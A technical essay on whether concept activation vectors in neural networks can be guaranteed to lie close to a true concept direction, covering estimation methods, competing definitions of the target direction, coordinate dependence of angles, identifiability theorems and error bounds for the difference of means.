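# Can concept activation vectors be guaranteed to lie close to the true concept direction?

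## Concept activation vectors and what a guarantee would say

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that an analyst could examine a trained image classifier in terms of such concepts. For instance, an analyst might test whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The network takes in pixels and has no output for stripes, so the analyst supplies a collection of striped pictures and looks for the concept in the network's intermediate activations.

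Each layer of such a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. A picture's activation at a chosen layer is the list that the layer produces for that picture. If the list has d entries, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space. CAVs rely on the assumption that striped pictures differ from other pictures by a shift in one consistent direction in this space.

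The usual tool for finding the shift is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and, when it classifies, compares the sum with a threshold. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, credit the idea to Alain and Bengio, who used probes to monitor how much class information each layer holds. Kim and colleagues replaced the classes with concepts chosen by the analyst and kept the probe's weights, which form an arrow at right angles to the boundary between striped and other pictures.

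### From pictures to a direction

The computation starts with the choice of a layer. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people became more accurate in the later layers, so the right layer depends on the concept. The layer also determines d, the number of dimensions, which is often very large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 dimensions for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, and 1,049,600 for the last layer of a more recent network.

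Next the analyst collects n pictures that show the concept (the concept set) and N random or concept-free pictures for comparison (the reference set). Any large image collection can supply reference pictures, but concept pictures are scarce. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, has about 50 for a typical concept. Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in one experiment. The analyst therefore has to locate a direction in a space of 100,000 dimensions from a few dozen examples, which raises the question of how accurate the result can be.

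There are two main ways to get the direction. One is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, usually a support vector machine or a logistic regression, and to take its weight vector, pointed towards the concept side. The result is a filter-CAV. The other way needs no training:

c = (mean activation of the concept set) − (mean activation of the reference set)

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use a regression that predicts the activations from the label, whereas a probe predicts the label from the activations. With binary labels, the solution, which they call a pattern-CAV, has the same direction as this difference of means. FastCAV uses the vector from the joint mean of both sets to the mean of the concept set. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that this vector is the difference of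 means multiplied by N/(n + N), so it has the same direction.

The last step is to divide the vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. This makes sense for classifier weights when the classifier separates its training examples perfectly and nothing penalises large weights. Longer weights then always fit slightly better, so the length at which training stops has no clear meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each of 148 concepts, and every one separated its training examples perfectly.

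### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Once the analyst has a CAV, the zebra question becomes a calculation. Write a(x) for the activation of picture x, h for the function that the remaining layers compute from an activation to the zebra score, and c for the CAV at unit length. The concept sensitivity of x is the rate at which the zebra score changes as its activation moves in the direction of c:

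S(x) = lim (t → 0) [h(a(x) + t·c) − h(a(x))] / t = ∇h(a(x)) · c

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score responds to each entry of the activation, and the dot product adds up those responses along the CAV. A positive S(x) means that a small push towards "striped" makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra" for that picture. Testing with CAVs (TCAV), the procedure of Kim and colleagues, then counts signs over the whole class:

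TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score near 1 means that the stripe direction raises the zebra score for almost every picture, a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and 0.5 counts as neutral. Because a different reference set gives a somewhat different CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the training with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a t-test finds that its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

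CAVs have uses beyond scoring. In steering, an operator adds a CAV to a model's activations, or subtracts it, to shift the output towards or away from a property. In shortcut removal, a developer retrains a classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to an irrelevant cue, such as a band-aid in photographs of skin lesions.

Each of these uses assumes that the CAV is the concept's own direction. Kim and colleagues first checked this visually, by sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV and generating images that strongly activate it. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes. This result is encouraging, but such checks don't measure how far off a CAV might be.

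### The form of the guarantee

Let v be the true concept direction, the one the CAV is meant to estimate. It has several rival definitions, and a guarantee has to name the one it uses. With v fixed, the statement sought is

P( angle between c and v ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε depends on n, N, d and a list of stated assumptions about how the examples were drawn and how activations vary. The probability refers to the draw of the two sets of pictures. With ε = 20° and δ = 0.05, an analyst who repeated the whole collection many times would get a CAV more than 20° away from v in at most one repetition out of twenty.

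How small ε must be depends on the use, but a bound close to 90° is always worthless because a randomly guessed direction is already likely to be near 90° from the true one. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of roughly 1/√d in size, which is about 0.003 for the ResNet50 layer.

A guarantee should bound the angle between c and v rather than the length of c − v, because that length can be large even when c points in exactly the right direction. For example, if c = 2v, the difference is as long as v itself, but every TCAV score is still correct because stretching a CAV never changes the sign of S(x). Length does matter in steering, but there the operator chooses it separately. Published experiments usually report the cosine of the angle, here called alignment, which is 1 when the estimate points in the same direction as v and 0 when it is at right angles to v.

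Statistical theory, however, mostly bounds lengths, so the guarantee requires converting a bound on length into a bound on angle. Here v keeps its natural length, which for a difference of means is the distance between the two population means. The estimate before normalisation is v + e, where e is the error vector. If e is at most r times as long as v, with r below 1, then the angle between v + e and v is at most arcsin r.

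The proof uses only elementary geometry and no results from the CAV literature. The estimate lies in a ball of radius r‖v‖ around the tip of v. Because r is below 1, the ball excludes the origin and the angle θ stays below 90°. The distance from the tip of v to the line through the origin and the estimate is ‖v‖ sin θ. This cannot exceed the distance from the tip of v to the estimate, which is at most r‖v‖, so sin θ ≤ r. The figures below are calculated from this rule.

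| Error length as a share of the length of v (r) | Largest possible angle | Smallest possible alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 0.866 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 0.436 |

The rule stops working at r = 1, because the error could then cancel v entirely. A long error also doesn't always mean a large angle, since an error that lies along v does not change its direction. An angle bound obtained this way can therefore be much larger than the true angle.

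### Four sources of error

A toy layer with two units and invented numbers shows where the angle can come from. Stripes raise unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged, so v = (1, 0). Brightness varies widely from picture to picture and raises both units equally. It is a distractor, meaning variation unrelated to the concept label.

Sampling error comes from having finitely many pictures. Suppose the striped pictures happen to be 0.1 brighter on average. The difference of means is then (1.1, 0.1), about 5° away from v. This error tends to shrink as both sets grow.

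The estimator's bias comes from the method, so more data does not remove it. The best classifier on this layer subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels brightness and leaves the stripes. It makes no mistakes, but its weights point along (1, −1), which is 45° from v. The difference of means does not have this bias here. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two methods agree if the activations within each set are Gaussian and spread equally in all directions, which they call strong assumptions. Brightness violates these assumptions in the toy layer.

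The choice of examples can also introduce bias. If the analyst took all the striped photographs in sunlight and the reference photographs indoors, the striped set might be brighter by 0.5 however many photographs it held. The difference of means would then converge to (1.5, 0.5), about 18° from v. The classifier's direction would stay at (1, −1), so the two methods are vulnerable to different problems, and neither is safer in general. This bias is a concern in real networks too. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues point out that a CAV can depend strongly on the reference set, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found in a melanoma classifier that changing the reference set could substantially alter what a CAV meant.

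These three errors add up in a simple way, because angles obey the triangle inequality. Let c∞ be the direction the same method would reach with unlimited pictures from the same sources, and c′ the direction it would reach with unlimited pictures from ideal sources, where the two sets differ on average in the concept alone. Then

angle(c, v) ≤ angle(c, c∞) + angle(c∞, c′) + angle(c′, v)

and the terms on the right are the sampling error, the bias from the choice of examples and the bias of the estimator, in that order. Only the sampling error is random. The failure probability δ therefore covers nothing else, and the other two terms need bounds of their own, from assumptions or from experiments.

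The fourth source of error concerns whether v exists, so it is not a term in the sum. Suppose the toy network registered vertical stripes in unit 1 and horizontal stripes in unit 2. An even mix of striped pictures would give a difference of means of (0.5, 0.5), which is 45° from the direction for either kind of stripe. The calculation still returns a CAV, but there is no single direction for it to be close to. A guarantee has to either assume that a single direction exists or include a test for whether it does.

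### Stability, accuracy and closeness

Much of the published evidence for the quality of CAVs concerns two other properties, which are easier to measure than closeness to v. One is stability, which means repeated runs give nearly the same vector. The other is classification accuracy, which is how well the CAV separates new pictures with the concept from those without it.

The toy classifier returns (1, −1) on every run and classifies without error, yet its vector is 45° from the true concept direction. Experiments on real networks show a milder mismatch between classification accuracy and alignment. Pahde and colleagues planted artificial concepts in image datasets so they could compare the same picture with and without the concept and measure the true shift in activation. Across the layers of VGG16, another standard image network, filter-CAVs separated the pictures better than pattern-CAVs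 but aligned less closely with the true direction.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately trained probes on the wrong pictures. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, collected 50 pictures that it wrongly classified as containing the concept, and used those pictures as the concept set for a second probe. Although its training set had no pictures of the concept, the second probe still classified the concept correctly 74% of the time on average, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects found in similar rooms. These results show that a probe can get most of its accuracy from things that tend to accompany the concept, such as road surface in pictures of cars, so accuracy can't guarantee that a CAV is close to v. They don't measure the distance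 to v itself, because v is unknown for these concepts.

Stability doesn't guarantee that a CAV is close to the true concept direction either. The significance test of Kim and colleagues checks whether TCAV scores stay consistently away from 0.5 over many reference sets, and a CAV that pointed to sunlight instead of stripes every time could pass it. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV around its limit falls roughly as 1/N, but they assume that the limit exists and do not bound its distance from v. They write that their focus is stability, and that it is hard to say which kind of CAV works best in practice without ground truth. TCAV scores may also be unstable even when the CAV is stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that when a concept has almost no influence on a class, S(x) stays near zero and its sign keeps flipping with tiny changes in the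 CAV.

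## Deciding what the true concept direction is

Researchers use at least five definitions of the true concept direction v. These definitions can give directions that are far apart in the same network, so a bound on the distance to one direction may be of little use in bounding the distance to another.

### Five candidate targets

One candidate is the population difference of means, the vector that the sample difference of means would reach with unlimited examples:

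v = E[a(x) | concept present] − E[a(x) | concept absent]

E is the average over a population of inputs. Pattern-CAVs and FastCAV converge to this direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that researchers who steer language models often estimate it from contrasting sets of prompts. The definition is easy to apply, but a different population gives a different vector, as with the sunlit photographs of stripes.

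A second definition avoids this by comparing each input with an edited copy of itself. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the same picture with and without the concept, the target is the average paired shift:

v = E[a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

Pahde and colleagues measured this shift for the artificial concepts they planted. Measuring it requires changing the concept and nothing else, which is easy for a planted mark but hard for a concept like "wooden".

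The third definition assumes that each activation is a sum of contributions from separate factors:

a(x) = b + z(x)·v + u₁(x)·w₁ + … + uₘ(x)·wₘ

In this linear generative model, z(x) is the amount of the concept in the input, each u is the amount of some distractor, and each w is the direction in which that distractor moves the activation. The target is the vector that multiplies z(x). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) connects this model to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on unlabelled activations to find many such directions at once.

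A fourth option is to define v by what it does to the model's output. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, proposed a test of this kind on the Alignment Forum. Take two sentences that differ only in gender, "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Copy the component along v from the first sentence's activation into the second's and let the network finish its computation. If v carries everything the network uses about gender, the prediction should match the first sentence:

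h(Pa(x⁺) + (I − P)a(x⁻)) ≈ h(a(x⁺))

In this formula P projects onto v, and h gives the model's whole output rather than a single class score.

Finally, there are the weights of the best population classifier, the target of a filter-CAV:

v = the w that minimises, together with b, E[loss(y, w·a(x) + b)]

where y is the concept label.

The first three definitions agree under fairly simple conditions. Suppose the linear model holds and z is either 0 or 1. The difference of means is then v plus, for each distractor, its direction w times the difference between its averages in the populations with and without the concept. It therefore equals v if every distractor has the same average in both populations. The paired shift equals v if the edit does not change the distractors.

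The classifier needs a stronger condition. If the activations in both populations are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, its weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means, by the standard theory of linear discriminants. The weights then point in the same direction as the difference of means only if multiplying that difference by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. This did not hold in the toy layer because of brightness.

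The direction defined by output can differ from all of these, or fail to exist, because a network can represent a concept without using it. Fabien's experiments on GPT-J, an early open language model with six billion parameters, show such a difference. The directions found by ordinary gender probes did poorly on the copying test, hardly better than the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". A direction optimised for the test did well, even on French sentences after training on English ones. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method because it worked much less well on web text with automatically swapped names and pronouns, and because removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

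For most uses of CAVs, the paired shift is the most natural choice of v because it describes how the activation changes when only the concept changes. The difference of means and the classifier weights are easier to estimate, but using either one requires a bound on its distance from the paired shift.

### Input-side and output-side directions

All five definitions assume that one direction can represent the concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, though researchers use that name for several claims. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of papers adopt it mainly to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized it for the last layer of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

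Such a model turns a text x into a final activation λ(x) and stores a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. It then assigns probabilities by

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept such as male→female supplies pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept W has an output-side direction γ_W if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all other such differences are positive multiples of γ_W. It follows from the probability formula that

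log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = α λ(x) · γ_W

for some positive number α that depends on the word pair. The output-side direction therefore works as a probe for the concept. It also lacks a fault of trained probes. As Park and colleagues point out, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could mix language into its gender direction, while γ_W would stay the same.

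The input-side direction λ_W comes from pairs of texts instead, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two texts should give different probabilities for W and the same probabilities for every concept that can vary independently of W. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English→French and English→Russian cannot. If the differences λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) for all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is λ_W. Park and colleagues prove that adding λ_W to an activation makes W more probable without changing the probabilities of the independent concepts, which is an exact version of the definition by output.

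The distinction matters for CAVs because the two main estimators give different kinds of direction. A difference of means is a difference between activations, so it estimates an input-side direction. A filter-CAV consists of classifier weights, which multiply activations as γ(y) does, so it estimates an output-side direction.

The directions λ_W and γ_W satisfy two conditions, λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. The second condition does not make λ_W parallel to γ_W. To relate the two, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product between output-side vectors with a causal inner product, which is any inner product that makes the directions of independent concepts perpendicular. If M is its matrix, then λ_W = Mγ_W up to length, so M converts a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it.

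Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that the values of any two independent concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows M to a family of matrices with d free positive numbers. They have no principle for choosing those numbers, so they set them all to 1, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors.

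They tested the theory on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except thing→part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. Steering also worked as predicted. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male→female direction changed it to "queen", and a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five.

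The perpendicular pairs alone can't show that M is the right matrix, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry almost everywhere, even where it should not appear. The steering results do not have this problem, but Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate layers, where most CAVs come from.

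The definition by output also doesn't always give a unique direction. The conditions λ_W · γ_Z = 0 fix a single direction only if d − 1 independent concepts have output-side directions that form a basis together with γ_W. In a large model, that requires thousands of concepts. With fewer, many directions satisfy the conditions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath raise this objection for intermediate layers. Let J be the matrix of first-order effects of an activation on the model's outputs. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect however long v₀ is, so no test of that effect can distinguish them. The argument is correct for the linearised network, but it requires a nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. A language model has far more possible output words than activation dimensions, so there may be no such v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue from the effective rank of J, which counts very weak effects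 as zero.

Their experiments cover five traits, such as politeness and formality, in two language models. Adding random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector had a negligible average effect on classifiers' scores for the output text. They also compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet outputs steered with either one scored about the same. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 should have partly opposite effects, though, so similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The experiments show that a coarse output test can't identify a unique direction, but they don't establish that a finer test would also fail.

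### Why angles depend on the network's coordinates

Even when v is clearly defined, the angle between v and a CAV depends on how the network stores its activations. Suppose a programmer replaces every activation a with a′ = Aa, where A is an invertible matrix, and makes the next layer first multiply by A⁻¹. The two steps cancel, so the network gives the same output for every input.

For example, the matrix A = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second unit by 10. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, we can do this without changing the function the network computes by multiplying that unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Two concepts with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) start out perpendicular. After the change, their directions are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the cosine between them is (1 − 100)/101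 ≈ −0.98, so they look almost like opposites.

Park and colleagues raise this problem for the final layer of a language model. The training objective depends on λ and γ only through the word probabilities, which stay the same if we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A. Penalties on large weights can favour one version over another, but for reasons unrelated to concepts.

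Differences of means and classifier weights respond to the change in different ways. Each population mean is multiplied by A, so the difference of means becomes Av. Classifier weights must keep giving the same score to the same input, and

w · a = (A⁻ᵀw) · (Aa)

so they become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The gradient of a class score follows the same rule as the weights. The table applies these rules to invented vectors with A = diag(1, 10), leaving the CAVs at their natural length.

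| Quantity | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Classifier weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Angle between the two | 0° | 79° |
| Gradient of the class score | (1, −2) | (1, −0.2) |
| Concept sensitivity along the difference of means | −1 | −1 |
| Concept sensitivity along the classifier weights | −1 | 0.98 |

The last two rows matter in practice for TCAV. With a difference of means, the factors A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the dot product, so the concept sensitivity has the same sign in every equivalent network. With classifier weights, the sign can flip because the weights and the gradient both change by A⁻ᵀ, and these factors don't cancel. A TCAV score based on a filter-CAV therefore depends partly on arbitrary scaling. A penalty on large weights makes this worse, because the fitted weights no longer follow the transformation rule exactly.

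Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts classifier weights into activation shifts consistently under all such changes of coordinates is the one that maps everything to zero. Any other conversion requires an additional choice, such as an inner product. Researchers still compare the two kinds of vector directly. For example, Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and co-authors that measures the cosine between steering vectors and probe weights, but this cosine is meaningful only relative to a chosen inner product.

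One reply is that the analyst has one trained network, with one set of coordinates, and nobody is going to rescale it. Yao and colleagues accept this. The angles in a particular network are facts about that network, so once the coordinates are fixed, a guarantee that bounds the angle between c and v is a legitimate mathematical theorem.

The angle between a CAV and the true concept direction isn't meaningful by itself. In the toy layer, an accidental difference in brightness moved the difference of means from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), an error of 5°. In the rescaled network, the same pictures give (1.1, 1) while v stays at (1, 0), an error of 42°. Concept sensitivities along both vectors keep their signs, so the TCAV scores don't change despite the larger angle. A threshold such as 20° therefore can't by itself separate good CAVs from bad ones across networks, or even across two layers of one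 network.

The freedom to choose coordinates also depends on where the analyst reads the activations. Attention layers in a language model compare "query" and "key" vectors by a dot product. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's function unchanged, even though it can change the angles within either space. This change does not affect the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, so this particular objection does not apply to angles there.

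One way to remove the arbitrariness is to measure angles relative to the spread of the activations:

cos_Σ(c, v) = cᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(cᵀΣ⁻¹c · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ under the change of coordinates, so the factors of A cancel and the angle stays the same. This calculation resembles the causal inner product, with activations in place of word vectors. However, the angle now depends on the inputs used to estimate Σ, and a few dozen pictures aren't enough to estimate a full covariance matrix in 100,000 dimensions.

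Another way is to show that training leads to the same geometry every time. Yao and colleagues ask for evidence of this across training runs before anyone attributes an angle to more than a single run. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove that any two perfectly trained networks have nearly the same activations at the chosen layer, up to a rigid motion, if training always leads to the same outputs and the later layers barely stretch or shrink distances. Rigid motions preserve the angles between activation shifts. The remaining discrepancy is at most a constant times √(2L + L²), where 1 + L bounds the stretching.

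This condition excludes the rescaled network, whose later layers must shrink one dimension tenfold. It is also strict, because even 10% distortion makes the square root 0.46, and 1% makes it 0.14. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test, although several common training techniques push networks towards it.

### What identifiability theorems deliver

A direction that recurs in every training run can still be the wrong one. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement between runs, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the factors that produced the data. Guaranteeing that a CAV lies close to the true concept direction requires structural identifiability, at least for the concept in question.

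Theorems of this kind differ in how much they leave undetermined. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes two standard levels of identifiability. Strong identifiability recovers the hidden factors up to their order, scale and offset. Weak identifiability recovers them only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix and an offset, so it still allows the kind of transformation that changed the cosine from 0 to −0.98.

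*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem closest to the CAV problem. The theorem assumes that each input is X = f(Z), where Z is a hidden vector and f is an unknown differentiable function that never maps two different hidden vectors to the same input. A concept is a linear projection of Z, defined by a vector q, and q · Z is the concept's value, such as how red an object is. The hidden coordinates need not be interpretable or match the real causes of the data.

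The data resemble an analyst's concept sets. There is one base dataset plus several filtered versions of it, each made by keeping inputs whose noisy concept values are close to some target. For a single concept with target value t, the filtered distribution is

p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) · exp(−(t − q · Z)² / 2σ²)

This assumes the filter is Gaussian, but the base distribution p can be almost anything. The concept vectors must also be linearly independent, and the filtered datasets must vary enough in which concepts they select on and at what values. For any two concepts, some dataset must select on the first and not on the second. If every red object is large and every large object is red, no method can tell the two concepts apart.

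Under these conditions, k concepts are identifiable from k + 2 datasets if the datasets are sufficiently varied. Earlier theorems in causal representation learning, which recover all the hidden factors, typically require at least as many datasets as Z has dimensions. If Z has 1,000 dimensions and only five concepts are of interest, seven datasets are enough, rather than at least 1,000.

The theorem recovers each concept's value for every input, up to scale and offset, but it does not recover the vector q in any fixed coordinates. Rajendran and colleagues explain that q · Z equals (Tq) · (T⁻ᵀZ) for any invertible matrix T, and since nobody observes Z directly, both descriptions fit any data equally well. They consider this harmless because the concept values stay the same. But T can change the angles between vectors, so the earlier problem with bounding angles remains. Also, q is used to read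 the concept's value, so it corresponds to classifier weights rather than to the shift that the concept causes.

The theorem also concerns a representation that someone fits to these datasets with unlimited data, rather than an existing network being audited. It gives no rate at which the error shrinks with the number of examples. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also examined two CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Held-out images of simple shapes clustered around the predicted planes, and the concept values from the two models were roughly linearly related. They caution that their theory does not explain this, because CLIP's training objective does not fit the assumptions.

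Most of the more recent theorems leave a similar ambiguity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which is relevant to image classifiers, shows that a supervised network with enough capacity and optimal training recovers the hidden factors that matter for its classes, up to linear mixing. This supports the assumption that linear probes can find such factors, but it gives no information about angles. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identifies the subspace that a family of linear tasks depends on, provided that the tasks are varied enough and the covariance of the inputs is known, but the directions within that subspace can still rotate.

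*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reaches the strong grade. It starts from a theorem showing that each factor can be recovered up to a transformation of that factor alone. If the observations are also a linear function of the factors, only the factors' order and scale remain unknown. When the observations are a network's activations, this fixes the direction of every coefficient vector in the third definition of v, because reordering and rescaling the factors does not turn their vectors. However, the proof assumes that the linear generative model is true, and whether a network satisfies this assumption is an empirical question.

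The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem for language models. Under certain conditions, a linear property of a representation holds either in every model with the same output distribution or in none. The output distribution can therefore determine whether a concept has a direction, even when it doesn't determine the angle between that direction and another.

### When no single direction exists

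Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, lists two assumptions behind any concept vector, either of which can fail. The activations of different concepts must be linearly separable, and those of one concept must be homogeneous enough for a single vector to capture most of the concept's meaning.

If separability fails, a flat boundary can't divide inputs with the concept from those without it. Concept activation regions, which Walker cites as a response to this problem, represent the concept by a region of activation space. This leaves no true direction v for an estimate to be close to, so a guarantee would have to bound something else, such as the share of new inputs that the region misclassifies.

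A concept boundary vector is still a single direction, but it is computed from the boundary between two concepts. The algorithm finds pairs of activations, a⁺ from one concept and a⁻ from the other, that mark the boundary. It scales each difference a⁺ − a⁻ to length 1 and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these scaled differences. That vector points in the direction of their average, so the method is in effect a difference of means restricted to the boundary.

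Walker compared boundary vectors with CAVs in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than the CAV did. Boundary vectors also added up more consistently: the vector from one digit to a second, plus the vector from the second to a third, was a better match for the vector from the first directly to the third. These results suggest that boundary vectors are useful for changing the network's output, but they do not show that the vectors are closer to a true direction. A strongly curved boundary would not have a true direction.

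Homogeneity fails when a concept needs several dimensions. Yao and colleagues mention language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, and the concept is "one day later". The shift from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the shift from Thursday to Friday. The seven shifts add up to zero, so the average paired shift is the zero vector even though the network represents the concept. The right target is the plane that contains the circle, and a guarantee would bound the angles between the estimated plane and the true one.

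Other concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), by Park, Choe and co-authors, represents such features as vectors with a definite length, and categories made of several such features as polytopes, which are many-dimensional versions of polygons. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews cases in which concepts interact or occupy subspaces of different sizes. It also reviews work that replaces directions with curved surfaces called concept manifolds.

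With paired inputs, an analyst can check whether the concept has a single direction before trying to bound the distance to it. The analyst scales each paired shift to length 1 and measures the length of the average of the scaled shifts. The result is 1 if all the shifts point the same way, 0.71 for the earlier example in which vertical and horizontal stripes activate separate units equally often, and 0 for the days of the week. In any real network, differences between inputs will keep the result below 1, so the analyst needs to compare it with the result for random pairs. Park and colleagues concluded from a similar comparison that thing→part has no linear representation in LLaMA-2.

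## Bounding the error of a difference of means

The difference of means is the easiest CAV to prove results about, because its error is the difference between two averages of noise. *ConEx* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting the image regions that matter for a concept, still computes CAVs this way on the grounds that they are more robust to perturbations than those from a trained classifier. This robustness is a form of stability and doesn't guarantee that a CAV is close to the true concept direction, so closeness has to be proved separately.

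### The expected error

Take the linear generative model for a concept that is either present or absent, and combine all the distractor terms into one noise vector u:

a = b + y·v + u

where b is a fixed baseline and y is 1 if the input shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Assume that u has mean zero and the same distribution in both groups, and that the examples are independent. The population difference of means is then v.

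Subtracting the two sample means cancels b:

c = v + (mean of u over the concept set) − (mean of u over the reference set)

Both noise averages have expectation zero, so c is an unbiased estimate of v. The average of n independent noise vectors has a covariance n times smaller than a single one, and the covariances of independent averages add up even when we subtract one from the other. Schnoor and colleagues state the result as

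E[c] = v,  Cov(c) = Σ₁/N + Σ₂/n

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the activations in the reference and concept populations. This needs no Gaussian assumption, and the two matrices may differ. A FastCAV's mean is smaller by the factor N/(n + N), and its covariance by the square of that factor. With equal groups it has a quarter of the variance but half the length, which leaves its direction exactly as uncertain.

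Write V for the covariance of c. The expected squared length of the error e = c − v is the sum of the variances of its entries, which is the trace of V:

E‖e‖² = tr(Σ₁)/N + tr(Σ₂)/n

As an invented example, suppose that d = 768, the noise has variance 1 in every direction (so Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the identity matrix), and v has length 3. With n = N = 50, the expected squared error is 768/50 + 768/50 = 30.7. Each entry of c is typically off by only 0.2, but the 768 errors together form an error vector of length about 5.5, nearly twice the length of v.

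Almost all of this error is perpendicular to v, because only one of the 768 dimensions lies along it. By Pythagoras,

typical alignment ≈ ‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + tr V) = 3/√39.7 ≈ 0.48

which is an angle of about 62°. The alignment varies by only about 0.03 from one draw to the next, so an analyst can't hope for a lucky sample.

Adding reference examples reduces the error only up to a point. Schnoor and colleagues note in *α-TCAV* that Cov(c) tends to Σ₂/n as N grows. With 50 concept examples and unlimited reference examples, the squared error is still 15.4 and the alignment is only about 0.61. An alignment of 0.95 requires a squared error of 0.97, which takes about 1,580 examples per group, or about 790 concept examples if reference examples are unlimited. The Broden collection has 120 images for each of its patterns, according to Schmalwasser and colleagues.

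### From expected error to an angle bound

A guarantee also needs a failure probability δ, and for that we need to limit how often the noise takes extreme values. The usual assumption is that u is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. The version used here is

E[exp(α·u)] ≤ exp(αᵀΣα/2) for every vector α

where Σ is the covariance of u. *On the concentration of subgaussian vectors and positive quadratic forms* (2023) uses the name "strictly subgaussian" for this property. Averaging independent examples preserves it, so e satisfies the same inequality with V in place of Σ.

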